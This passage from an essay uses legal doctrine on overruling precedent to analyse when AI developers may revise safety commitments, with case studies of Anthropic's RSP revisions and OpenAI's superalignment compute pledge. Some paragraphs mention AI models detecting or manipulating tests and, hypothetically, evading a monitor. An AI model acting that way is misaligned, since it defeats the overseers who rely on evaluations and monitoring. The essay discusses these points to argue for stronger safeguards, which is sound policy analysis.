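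The trial judge in Taylor's case had heard evidence against each belief. Most of the evidence from ethicists was that physician-assisted death did not differ ethically from other end-of-life practices that were very likely to end in death. Experts also testified that the predicted abuse of vulnerable people had not occurred in Belgium, the Netherlands or Oregon, which had allowed assisted dying. The judge thought this foreign experience supported only weak inferences about Canada. An appeal court held that she should have followed the 1993 ruling anyway. The Supreme Court disagreed. It said that the evidence before her, if accepted, could undermine all three beliefs, and that this was enough to reopen the question. The Court then decided separately whether the ban was constitutional. A developer can likewise have good reason to review a commitment and still find that it should keep it.

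The Court then limited the exception in *R. v. Comeau* (2018). Gerard Comeau bought more alcohol in Quebec than his home province of New Brunswick allowed, and police stopped him on the way home. Canada's constitution requires each province to admit goods from the others "free", and a historian testified that its drafters had meant free trade. The trial judge accepted this and departed from a 1921 precedent. The Supreme Court reversed him, holding that the exception was "not a general invitation" to reopen settled law on any kind of evidence. It reasoned that the historian had given a description and opinion of old events, not evidence that society had changed, and that departing from precedent on such an opinion would "cede the judge's primary task to an expert".

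*Beer, Bedford, and beyond*, a commentary by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, explains that trial judges may respond to changes in law or society since the precedent, but only an appeal court may overrule a precedent because it was wrong from the start. ruleoflaw.ca's *Comeau is a Casualty of Confused Doctrine* objects that the Court's new insistence on "extraordinary exceptions" seems at odds with *Bedford*. The objection has some force, because *Bedford* allowed for a change in the evidence, and a historian's findings count as evidence.

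The distinction between changed facts and an original mistake is still useful for safety commitments. A developer can overturn its own policy as an appeal court can overturn a precedent, so it is free to correct an original mistake, but it should say that it is doing so. If it says instead that the facts have changed, it can avoid explaining how it made the mistake and which of its other commitments rest on the same reasoning.

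### Four kinds of change

*Carter* also provides a method, which is to list the beliefs that supported the old rule and check each against evidence that has appeared since. Applied to AI, this method separates four kinds of change that a developer may cite.

| What has changed | Example | Is it a changed fact? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence about the danger | Experiments find that a feared ability gives attackers little help | Yes |
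| Evidence about the safeguards | Researchers find a way around a protection, or a cheaper one that works as well | Yes |
| What rivals or governments do | A competitor releases an equally capable model without protections | Sometimes |
| The developer's own costs | Safety testing delays a release and customers leave | Almost never |

Evidence about the danger or the safeguards bears directly on why the developer made the promise. The developer's own costs do not, because it made the promise so that it would act safely even when that was expensive. But harm to other people is relevant. If a filter meant to stop weapons research also blocks thousands of medical researchers, that is evidence about how well the safeguard works.

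It is hardest to decide whether rivals' conduct should count as a changed fact. The best argument for counting it is that a safety commitment should reduce the risk to the public, which depends on what all developers do. If one company stops work while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the cautious one loses its ability to do research on the most advanced models and much of its influence over policy. Anthropic gave this as a reason for its February 2026 revision. A developer may also have made its promise believing that others would follow. If they plainly refuse, that belief has proved wrong, as did the beliefs behind Canada's 1993 ruling. Courts also count other people's behaviour as a fact, as in *Wayfair*, where the change was in how people shopped.

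The argument is strongest when a rival's conduct reduces the protection the commitment provides. Suppose a developer keeps a model that can design dangerous viruses behind strict controls, and a competitor then publishes an equally capable model for anyone to download. The first developer's controls now prevent much less harm. The argument is weakest when the rival only makes the commitment more expensive to keep. If a company expects to lose customers to a faster competitor, the change is in its own costs, even if it presents this as a fact about the competitor.

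A pause commitment falls between these cases. Whether a pause would leave the world less safe depends on how careless the company's rivals are, whether they would slow down if the company did, and how much good the company would do by staying at the front. Those are questions of fact, but a company that wants to continue is badly placed to answer them. The company also knew it had competitors when it made the promise, so competition counts as a change only if it has turned out differently than the company expected. A record of rivals behaving badly is stronger evidence than a forecast that they will.

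A developer that thinks rivals' conduct matters can say so when it makes the promise. One such term in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and will delay its own work until it can. A term like this prevents a later dispute about whether rivals' conduct is relevant, but it also settles who benefits from doubt. Here Anthropic does, because the duty begins only when the evidence about rivals is strong, and Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell. The opposite default would require Anthropic to match those protections unless it had strong evidence that a competitor lacked them.

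Government action can be treated the same way. If a new law requires every company to run the test a developer had promised to run, the promise may become largely redundant. If a government repeals a law, the facts have changed for a developer only if its promise depended on the law binding its competitors. Otherwise, the repeal merely makes it tempting to drop the promise.

### Applying the test to revisions

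The first version of Anthropic's RSP set a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, obtain resources and keep running without human help. A model that reached the threshold would automatically require stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a checkpoint, so that reaching it led to more testing and faster preparation of the safeguards but did not itself require them. Anthropic explained in its changelog that it had chosen the original threshold to have one in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for the stronger safeguards.

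This was the right kind of reason because it concerned the danger, and Anthropic stated the change openly. It also added a new threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development. But the changelog gave Anthropic's conclusion without the evidence. Readers could not tell whether new experiments had made replication look less dangerous or whether staff had only reconsidered what they already knew, which would be closer to *Comeau* than to *Carter*. To pass the test, Anthropic would have needed to name the harm it feared in 2023 and say what it had learned about that harm since. It should also have said how close its models were to the replication threshold, because dropping a requirement that is about to apply deserves more suspicion than dropping a remote one.

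A smaller revision in May 2025 is a clearer case of reassessment. Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal a model. It argued that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) was more likely to lead to this than theft. The argument may well be right, but it doesn't rely on any event or test result that came after the original standard, so the revision should count as correcting a mistake.

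Suppose a developer has promised to switch by a certain date to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Its researchers then find a mathematical weakness in the encryption it uses now. This is a clear change in the facts, because the timetable assumed that the existing encryption would remain safe until the switch. The developer now has a specific reason to doubt that assumption and bring the date forward.

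If the developer has to keep the details secret because publishing them could help attackers, outsiders can't check the evidence directly. The developer could still show its work to a government cybersecurity agency and ask the agency to state publicly whether the weakness is real. Developers could handle other revisions that rest on secret evidence the same way, by asking a public body with the necessary expertise to confirm that the evidence exists and supports the claim. Anthropic could have asked for this kind of confirmation in 2024 if its reasons for downgrading the replication threshold were too sensitive to publish.

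### How far one test should move an estimate

Much of the evidence about danger comes from capability tests, and a developer under pressure may treat one reassuring result as a changed fact. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, tells us how much a result should matter:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if the model is dangerous ÷ chance of the result if it is safe)

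Suppose a developer has promised strong safeguards for any model that could seriously help someone build a biological weapon. Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model could do so (all numbers here are invented). The test finds no sign of the ability. A safe model would give that result 90% of the time, but a dangerous one would still give it 60% of the time, because testers often fail to draw out everything a model can do. The odds of danger start at 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 60/90 lowers them to about 0.29, or a probability of 22%.

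| Test and result | Chance if dangerous | Chance if safe | New estimate of danger (was 30%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous test, no sign of the ability | 60% | 90% | 22% |
| Ambiguous test, sign of the ability | 40% | 10% | 63% |
| Sensitive test, no sign of the ability | 5% | 95% | 2% |

The ambiguous test takes the developer from 70% to 78% sure that the model is safe. If the developer needs to be 81% sure, as in the earlier example of the decision rule, it should keep the safeguards. The sensitive test would have settled the matter. Three reassuring results from the ambiguous test would make the developer 89% sure if the runs were independent, but the runs are likely to share the same weakness. If the testers do not know how to draw out the ability, they will miss it every time.

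Real tests have had such weaknesses. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy updates page that in 2024 some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage. When a test is this ambiguous, it is better to add a second source of evidence than to treat the result as grounds for relaxing the commitment.

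### Loosening and tightening

In the example, a reassuring result from the ambiguous test lowers the estimate of danger by 8 percentage points, while an alarming one raises it by 33. Testers usually learn more from finding an ability than from failing to find it, though the reverse would be true of a test that raised many false alarms. This is one reason a developer might be right to tighten a commitment after a single alarming result but refuse to loosen it after a single reassuring one.

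There are also reasons to demand stronger evidence for loosening a commitment than for tightening it, even when the tests are equally informative in both directions. Mistaken loosening can allow permanent harm. The developer also tends to gain from loosening, and a company that wants a certain answer will look harder for evidence that supports it and stop once it finds some. Outsiders have less reason to suspect a company's motives when it tightens a commitment against its own interests. Anthropic's policy contains a mild version of this asymmetry. The company says it will strive not to make its published safety goals less ambitious simply because it has been unable to achieve them.

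The main objection is that this makes safeguards easy to add and hard to remove, so useless ones accumulate and take up the time of people who could be doing better work. Anthropic found that testing its models every three months made its teams favour frequency over thoroughness, so it extended the interval to six. This formally loosened the requirement, but it may have made the tests better. A developer may also hesitate to adopt a safeguard in an emergency if it expects never to be able to remove it. Tightening can also be self-interested, since a large company may welcome a standard that smaller competitors cannot afford to meet.

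These objections support a limited asymmetry. The stronger requirement should apply where a mistake could cause permanent harm, and a developer should be free to replace a safeguard with one that protects at least as well. A developer could also introduce an emergency measure on thin evidence if the measure expires after, say, six months unless the developer can justify keeping it. This allows the developer to act quickly without committing itself to every precaution it tries.

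The asymmetry matters most for commitments that rely on tests and monitoring. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. For models that can automate the work of top research teams, it recommends very high standards of evidence, because such models might be good at deception and might also do much of the research behind the risk assessment. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which is another reason not to relax a commitment based on a good test result.

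Suppose a developer's commitment relies on people noticing misconduct by watching what a model does, and an experiment then shows that a model told to evade the monitor can do so. The experiment would measure the model's ability more than its inclination, but a safeguard that relied on models being unable to evade the monitor would have lost its factual basis even if most models never tried. That would be enough to justify a precaution such as adding a second monitor that works differently. A developer that wanted to relax its monitoring instead would have to explain why the result did not apply to its own models. A clean record under the same monitor would be weak evidence, because a model that evaded the monitor would also have a clean record.

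## Test whether the commitment can be carried out

A commitment can be based on sound facts and still fail because the people who must follow it cannot tell what it requires. Courts call such a rule unworkable. A developer that says its commitment is unworkable may be right, or it may find a clear rule inconvenient.

### Garcia and the "traditional" functions of government

In *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled its 1976 decision exempting state and local governments from federal wage rules in areas of "traditional governmental functions." Four months after the 1976 decision, San Antonio's public transit system told its employees that it no longer owed them overtime under federal law. Joe Garcia and several colleagues later sued for the pay. The trial judge ruled that running a transit system was a traditional function of government.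 Three federal appeals courts and a state appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion.

The Supreme Court listed other rulings that were just as hard to reconcile. Judges had protected licensing drivers but not regulating traffic, and running an airport but not regulating air transport. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for a majority of five, could find no "organizing principle" separating the two groups. He acknowledged that judges can normally develop a workable standard case by case. But the Court had already spent about 40 years trying to draw a similar line in tax law. In 1911 it said that supplying water was not an essential function of government, and in 1937 it held the opposite under the same legal standard. It gave up that distinction in 1946.

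Blackmun considered other ways to draw the line. A test based on history would require judges to decide arbitrarily how old a tradition had to be. If they instead protected only "necessary" services, hardly any might qualify, because a state can usually pay a private company to do the work. He thought better wording would not help, because any such test invites unelected judges to decide which state policies they like. The Court therefore rejected the rule as "unsound in principle and unworkable in practice".

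The Secretary of Labor was on Garcia's side, but the Justice Department's *Supplemental Brief for the Secretary of Labor* urged the Court to keep the principle and clarify the test. It proposed protecting a service only if states had generally been providing it before the federal government began to regulate the field. Garcia would have won under that rule too, because most cities took over their transit systems only after federal aid became available.

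Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting with three colleagues, thought the majority had misread the 1976 decision. In his view, it told judges to weigh the federal interest against the state's, so they did not need a general definition of a traditional function. Blackmun himself had described it that way in 1976. Powell also pointed out that a unanimous Court had applied the test less than three years earlier. Still, the conflicting rulings came from judges who were trying to follow the decision, and it is not obvious that more weighing of interests would have made their rulings more consistent.

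### How much confusion is enough

The Court has often called a precedent unworkable on much weaker evidence. *The Unworkable Unworkability Test* (Stark, 2005) examines eight cases in which the Court gave unworkability as a reason for overruling. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the Court said that two recent precedents had "defied consistent application by the lower courts", but the only lower-court evidence it cited was one judge's remark that colleagues in a single case had read them differently. Justice Thurgood Marshall replied that hardly any decision would be safe by that standard. In a 1996 case, the Court again cited confusion, although lower courts had been almost unanimous.

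Stark argues that confusion over a precedent is a reason for the Court to clarify it, which is part of the Court's job, rather than overrule it. She treats *Garcia* as an exception because no clarification would have given judges a standard they could apply. She also warns that lower courts sometimes misapply a precedent because they dislike it, which can look like confusion. The Court has never defined unworkability. Ziegler (2018), in *Taming Unworkability Doctrine*, notes that scholars have written relatively little about its meaning, even though it was central to *Janus* and *Wayfair*.

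A safety commitment can be considered unworkable if competent people who apply it in good faith to the same evidence reach inconsistent results or cannot reach a result. Some disagreement about borderline cases is normal. In *Janus*, as Murrill recounts, the Court complained that the line between two kinds of union expense was impossible to draw "with precision", but few rules would meet that standard.

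A developer can measure the disagreement by giving two teams the same test records for 20 past and hypothetical models and asking each team which models cross a threshold. Suppose, in an invented example, that the teams agree on 12. If each team answers "yes" half the time, they would agree on about 10 by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible: (12 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10) = 0.2. If the teams agreed on 18, kappa would be 0.8, and the developer would have a workable rule with two hard cases.

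### Three different complaints

People who say that a rule "doesn't work" may mean that nobody can apply it, that applying it takes a lot of resources, or that they dislike the results. Each complaint needs different evidence.

| Complaint | Evidence that would support it | Reasonable response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody can apply the rule consistently | Independent teams reach different answers from the same evidence, or no known method gives an answer | Repair the rule |
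| Applying the rule costs too much | Records of staff time and delays, and ideally a cheaper method that finds the same problems | Weigh the cost against the protection |
| The rule gives an unwelcome answer | Independent teams agree on the answer, and the developer objected only after learning it | Keep the rule, unless the answer is wrong about the danger |

To tell expense from unworkability, a developer can ask whether more money or staff would solve the problem. If it cannot finish its tests on time with five evaluators but could with ten, the rule is expensive but workable. If no evaluator knows how to measure the required quantity, hiring more of them may not help. Expense can still justify a revision, especially if the work takes people away from better safety research, but the developer then has to argue that the protection is not worth the money and staff it requires, and cannot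 claim that it had no choice.

It is harder to detect when a rule is clear but its answer is unwelcome, because a developer may sincerely come to see the rule as unclear once it knows what the rule requires. Staff may also hesitate to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if the consequence would be expensive, and their hesitation can look like honest uncertainty. Telling confused judges from reluctant ones poses the same difficulty. At least one of the two teams in the comparison should therefore come from outside the company, and neither should know what the developer would have to do if the answer were yes.

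### The first year of the RSP

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024, after about a year under the first version of the RSP. It reported several lapses and judged that all of them posed minimal risk to the safety of its models. The lapses are useful examples because the company explained what went wrong and how it changed the policy in response.

Anthropic finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and said the delay had allowed its teams to improve the tests. It then clarified how to count the interval, which the old policy had defined ambiguously, and lengthened it to six months. The clarification fixed a defect, but the longer interval addressed a different complaint, about the time careful testing takes, and it also loosened Anthropic's obligation. If only the calendar triggered a test, a dangerous ability that appeared just after one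 round could now go unnoticed for six months. A two-week grace period would have covered the three-day delay, and a quick check halfway through the longer interval would have limited the loss of protection.

The policy's sixfold scaling buffer is an example of an unworkable commitment. It was a safety margin meant to ensure that tests gave a warning while a model was still well short of a dangerous level. Anthropic had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this margin, and it said it could not confidently predict the margin with its techniques. It relied on observations and rough predictions instead, and amended the policy to note the problem. Anthropic thought the risk was small because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew.

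Anthropic was right to admit that it could not measure the buffer, but the amendment did not replace the lost protection. Anthropic doubled the testing interval at the same time, and a safety margin matters more when tests are further apart, because models have longer to improve in between. Until it could measure the buffer, Anthropic had a reason to test more often or to set its warning threshold at a lower level of ability.

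The policy had also specified placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously. Anthropic replaced them with tasks that it considered a better measure of the same standard, which was work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It did this without first amending the policy, although the text could be read as requiring an amendment. The old tasks could have given consistent results, but they would have been a worse measure of the danger, so it was sensible to replace them and keep the standard. However, a company that chooses its own tests can choose ones its model is likely to pass. Anthropic could have answered that concern by running the old and new tasks on the same model and publishing both results.

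Some of Anthropic's evaluations lacked basic techniques. The rule could be carried out, but Anthropic had not fully followed it, so the company was right to keep the requirement and start tracking the gaps.

Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better process for tracking compliance. The unmeasurable buffer and the outdated tasks are evidence for more flexibility, while the late evaluations and missing techniques are mostly evidence for better tracking.

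### Repairs short of abandonment

The simplest repair is to clarify the text. Version 3.0 of the RSP, published in February 2026, set a threshold for models able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one. Readers noted that this could mean either that AI doubled the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve or that it doubled researchers' productivity. On 2 April Anthropic published version 3.1, which adopted the first meaning, along with a marked-up copy showing the changes.

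The two meanings can differ greatly, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power. As a hypothetical example, if computing power were fixed and progress rose with the square root of researchers' productivity, doubling productivity would speed up progress by only about 41% (√2 ≈ 1.41). Productivity would have to quadruple for progress to double. So a model could meet the threshold under one meaning and fall well short of it under the other.

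Anthropic said the change did not significantly alter the substance of the policy. The original wording supports this, since it refers to AI progress and not to researchers. But for anyone who had read it as referring to researchers, the new version raised the capability threshold. A developer that clarifies a threshold should say whether any of its current models would cross it under one reading but not the other. If none would, the clarification is unlikely to be a way of avoiding a duty that was about to apply.

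Another repair is to replace the test or trigger with a better one. Under the earlier RSP, once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. It was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, so when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage report for every future model clearly more capable than that one. Comparing a new model with a known one is easier than deciding whether it can automate research. This repair also left Anthropic less discretion, because it had to write the report even if it decided that the model was below the threshold.

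A developer can also narrow a commitment by removing only the part that causes trouble, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers. Anthropic's reasons concerned the danger rather than workability, but the same method would suit a rule that evaluators can apply to all but a few unusual models.

A developer could instead suspend a requirement for a stated time. None of the revisions listed on Anthropic's policy updates page does this, though the scaling buffer would have been a good candidate. Anthropic could have suspended the buffer for six months while continuing to test every three months. The requirement would then have returned automatically unless the company published evidence that it still could not measure the buffer. A suspension needs an end date because without one it is hard to distinguish from a repeal.

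If these repairs fail, abandoning the rule may be justified. In *Garcia*, the Court pointed to decades of unsuccessful attempts in tax law and explained why the obvious alternatives would fail too. A developer should be able to give a similar account of what it tried.

### Vague drafting and rough early rules

A developer could exploit the workability test by writing a vague commitment, taking credit for it, and later citing the vagueness as a reason to drop it. Current frameworks are vague enough to allow this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI scored all 12 companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Staff at such a company might disagree in good faith about what its framework requires, but the company's own wording would have caused the disagreement.

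Developers can reply that early rules for a new technology have to be rough. Airlines and nuclear operators refined their safety practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents, while AI developers are writing rules for abilities that no model has yet. SaferAI accepts that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic's first year also supports this reply, because some of the requirements it struggled to meet were very specific, such as the sixfold buffer and the named tasks. A more precise policy in 2023 might have led to more such failures.

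But the need for rough early rules is a better reason to repair them than to repeal them. A developer that knows a term is provisional can say so and say when it will revisit the term, as Anthropic partly did by calling its tasks placeholders. A developer that gave no such warning should have to try clarifying a vague term before citing its vagueness as a reason to drop the commitment.

The replacement should face the same test as the original. In version 3.0, Anthropic said it could not yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be needed. It therefore replaced its earlier system of fixed safety levels, in its recommendations for the industry, with a standard that developers make "a strong argument" for safety. This avoids committing anyone to tests that may soon be outdated. But competent people are likely to disagree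 about which arguments are strong, and Anthropic acknowledged that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Without them, the new standard may be harder to apply consistently than the old one.

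## Identify who has relied on the commitment

Even if a developer can show that the facts have changed, or that nobody can apply its rule, it may still owe something to people who acted on the old promise. In the decision rule, *R* stands for what those people would lose. To estimate *R*, the developer has to find out who they are and what they did, and then decide which of their losses count, a question on which judges disagree sharply.

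### What courts count as reliance

Murrill distinguishes economic, governmental and societal reliance. Economic reliance means investing time, effort or money based on a rule. Even this kind weighs very little when the rule concerns court procedure or evidence.

Governmental reliance is what legislators, police officers and other officials do because of a rule. In 2009, when the Supreme Court narrowed officers' power to search the car of someone they had arrested, Justice Samuel Alito objected that police trainers had taught the old rule for more than 25 years. The Court sometimes gives such claims little attention, as in *Janus*, where it dismissed in a footnote the argument that state legislators had relied on the precedent it was overruling when they wrote laws on union fees.

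Societal reliance is the way people in general come to live around a rule, and it caused the main dispute. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), three Supreme Court justices wrote the controlling opinion, which reaffirmed the core of *Roe v. Wade* (1973), which had recognised a constitutional right to abortion. They asked how overruling *Roe* would harm those who had "relied reasonably on the rule's continued application". They conceded that the classic example is a business that plans precisely in advance, whereas an abortion usually follows an unplanned pregnancy, and couples could adjust their plans almost at once if a state banned it. But the justices thought this view of reliance was too narrow, because for two decades people had made choices about their relationships and their place in society knowing that abortion was available if contraception failed. They wrote that nobody could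 measure that reliance exactly, but that the Court could not dismiss it.

Thirty years later, the Supreme Court (2022) overruled both decisions in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Alito, writing for the majority, agreed with *Casey* that nobody had relied on *Roe* in the conventional sense, and he refused to count the broader kind of reliance. Measuring that reliance meant judging how the right had affected society and women's lives. The two sides gave conflicting accounts, and he thought a court had no expertise to choose between them. He wrote that the Court's cases emphasise "very concrete reliance interests", like those in property and contract. He added that women could defend their interests by voting and lobbying, because the ruling returned the question to legislatures.

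Alito was right that almost anyone can claim intangible reliance and that such claims are hard to check. But a loss that is hard to measure may still be large, and his rule favours people who happen to have contracts. The Court has been less strict when the reliance was visible. In 2000 it kept the rule that police must warn suspects of their rights, partly because the warnings had become "embedded in routine police practice". Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that opinion, although he had mocked the reliance argument in *Casey* as "generalized assertions about the national psyche". One difference is that anyone could confirm the police practice by watching an arrest.

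Brian Roberts (*In Search of Lost Reliance*, 2026) complains that the Court has no clear standard for assessing reliance and adjusts its view to suit the result it wants. He would exclude some kinds of reliance and judge the rest more objectively.

For AI commitments, the amount of reliance a developer finds depends mostly on whether it follows *Casey* or *Dobbs*. Few people sign contracts that mention a safety framework, so a developer that followed *Dobbs* would put *R* close to zero nearly every time, while one that followed *Casey* could find reliance almost everywhere. Alito's point about voting applies poorly here, because people who lose the protection of a company's promise have no vote in the company. They can ask a legislature to replace the promise with a law, but that may take years. A sensible compromise is to count diffuse reliance if it has left evidence that an outsider can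 inspect, such as a statute or a change of career.

### Who may have relied

| Who | What they may do because of a commitment | Where to look for evidence | Would *Dobbs* count it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Take a job, stay in one or change field | Recruitment posts, offer letters, exit statements | Probably, if they gave up something of value |
| Other developers | Copy the commitment, or hold back because a rival has promised to | Matching text, board papers | Rarely |
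| Legislators | Build a law around developers' frameworks, or put one off | Statutes, committee reports, testimony | Doubtful |
| Customers | Choose a supplier or sign a long contract | Contracts, procurement records | Yes |
| Investors | Buy shares or accept a lower return | Prospectuses, investor presentations | Yes |
| The public | Stop pressing for other protection | Records of campaigns | No |

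The evidence of reliance is strongest for legislators and other developers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic's. According to the analysis, these frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A Code of Practice spells out the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models.

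Copying a commitment is weaker evidence of reliance than it looks. A company that borrowed Anthropic's text because it was well drafted loses nothing when Anthropic changes the original, unless it also took on expensive safeguards because it expected Anthropic to bear the same cost. A company that merely hoped to overtake a rival during a pause has a weak claim. The majority in *Slaughter* similarly thought Congress's reliance was not "legitimate".

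Legislators have a better claim to have relied on the commitment. SB 53 holds developers to their own frameworks, so a developer that weakens its framework also weakens its legal duty, and legislators would need to pass an amendment to restore it. The most serious form of legislative reliance is deciding that a law is unnecessary because the commitment exists. This is harder to document, because the legislature may leave no record of its reasons.

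Customers and investors can protect themselves better than the other groups. A hospital that cares about a supplier's security standards can write them into the contract, and an investor can sell. If they did neither because they trusted the published commitment, their losses are real, but a developer should ask for evidence of that trust, such as a purchasing decision that cites the framework.

Most people protected by a safety commitment have never heard of it, so they have not relied on it. They would still suffer if the developer wrongly dropped it, but the decision rule already includes that harm in *D*, the damage if the argument for revision is mistaken. Adding it to *R* would count it twice. *R* should include only people who acted differently because of the commitment, such as campaigners who stopped asking for a law once a company had promised to do what the law would have required.

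### OpenAI's promise of computing power

One OpenAI pledge shows several of these problems. On 5 July 2023, the company announced a team to work on "superalignment", its name for the problem of keeping human control over AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute is computing power, which comes mainly from specialised chips that are expensive and often scarce.

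OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit. It followed the pledge in the opening paragraph by saying that it was looking for excellent researchers and engineers to join, and it told machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reported that Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount" and that most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team had joined the new one. Researchers from other parts of the company moved too.

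Experiments on large models need a great deal of computing power, and OpenAI put the promise next to the invitation to apply, so it had good reason to expect that applicants might connect the two. This does not prove that any particular person joined because of the chips.

Less than a year later, about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune magazine that OpenAI had never kept the promise. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team received a much smaller share through the company's ordinary quarterly budget. The team's leaders could ask for more computing power between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused. The team published one notable paper, on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and a source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

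According to one source, nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the first reading, OpenAI was far behind by May 2024, while under the last it could have delivered almost nothing and still been on schedule. In the announcement, OpenAI also committed the compute to the problem, not expressly to the team, and said that many teams would contribute, so it might have counted work done elsewhere. A reasonable applicant would probably not have guessed any of this from the announcement.

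Kahn's sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, briefly dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which fits the sources' central claim.

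Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members to other work. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by describing an approach that put more weight on testing models in development than on theories about controlling future ones. Fortune (2024) reported that by August around half of OpenAI's safety staff had left in recent months. Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman went to Anthropic. The lack of compute cannot explain all these departures, since Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on another team, said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle very capable AI responsibly.

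A preference for testing current models might have been a good reason to revise the pledge, but OpenAI did not announce a revision before it disbanded the team. If the company had said in late 2023 that it would provide much less compute, researchers who had relied on the pledge could have planned smaller experiments or looked for work elsewhere. Instead, they spent months asking for resources that the company had apparently decided not to give them.

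### Relying on a document that may change

Most safety frameworks allow the developer to amend them, which raises the question of whether anyone should rely on them. The Supreme Court faced a similar question in *Loper Bright* (2024), as Brian Roberts recounts, when it overruled a doctrine that had required judges to defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Because the doctrine let agencies change their readings as often as they liked, the Court concluded that it "affirmatively destroys" reliance.

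When a developer reserves the right to amend its safety framework, people can still reasonably rely on the developer to follow the current version and to use whatever procedure it has set out for amendments. Similarly, a tenant whose landlord can end the lease with a month's notice should not plan on staying for ten years, but can plan on having the month. The developer has warned readers that the text may change, but not that it may ignore the text while it is still in force or change it without telling them.

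They can sometimes rely on more. OpenAI's compute pledge covered four years, and stating a period encourages people to plan for that long. OpenAI warned that its research priorities would evolve, but it gave no such warning about the compute.

A developer's silence can also make reliance reasonable. According to Williams and Freund, many people read Anthropic's pause commitment as binding despite its escape clause, and the company did not correct them. A specialist who had studied the clause would have a weaker complaint than a job applicant who had heard only a short version of the commitment. In general, a developer that knows people have taken its commitment as a firm promise should either correct them or accept the consequences of their belief.

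### When the law protects reliance

In American contract law, the doctrine of promissory estoppel can protect people who relied on a promise without having a contract. A court can enforce the promise if its maker should reasonably have expected someone to act on it, that person did act, and only enforcement would avoid an injustice. The court may limit the remedy to what the person lost by relying on it.

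In *Grouse v. Group Health Plan* (1981), a Minnesota pharmacist accepted a job offer, resigned from his old job and turned down another offer. The new employer then hired someone else. It could lawfully have dismissed him at any time after he started, but the state's supreme court still held that he could recover what he had lost by resigning and declining the other offer. The employer's freedom to dismiss him later did not make it unreasonable for him to resign.

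A researcher who left another job for OpenAI's team could make a similar argument, but would probably struggle to win. Courts want a clear and definite promise, and nobody had settled what the 20% meant. Employment contracts often state that they replace all earlier promises. The researcher would also have to prove a financial loss, which is difficult for someone who earned a high salary throughout. Even a successful claim would bring money rather than chips. Legislators and members of the public would find it even harder to bring a claim.

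The law on deceptive business practices, by contrast, does not require proof that a particular person relied on anything. The FTC, the agency at issue in *Slaughter*, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and to affect their decisions. The FTC need not show that the company intended to deceive. A company that made a promise sincerely and later withdrew it openly may have deceived nobody, but a company that keeps advertising a safeguard after dropping it faces a much greater legal risk.

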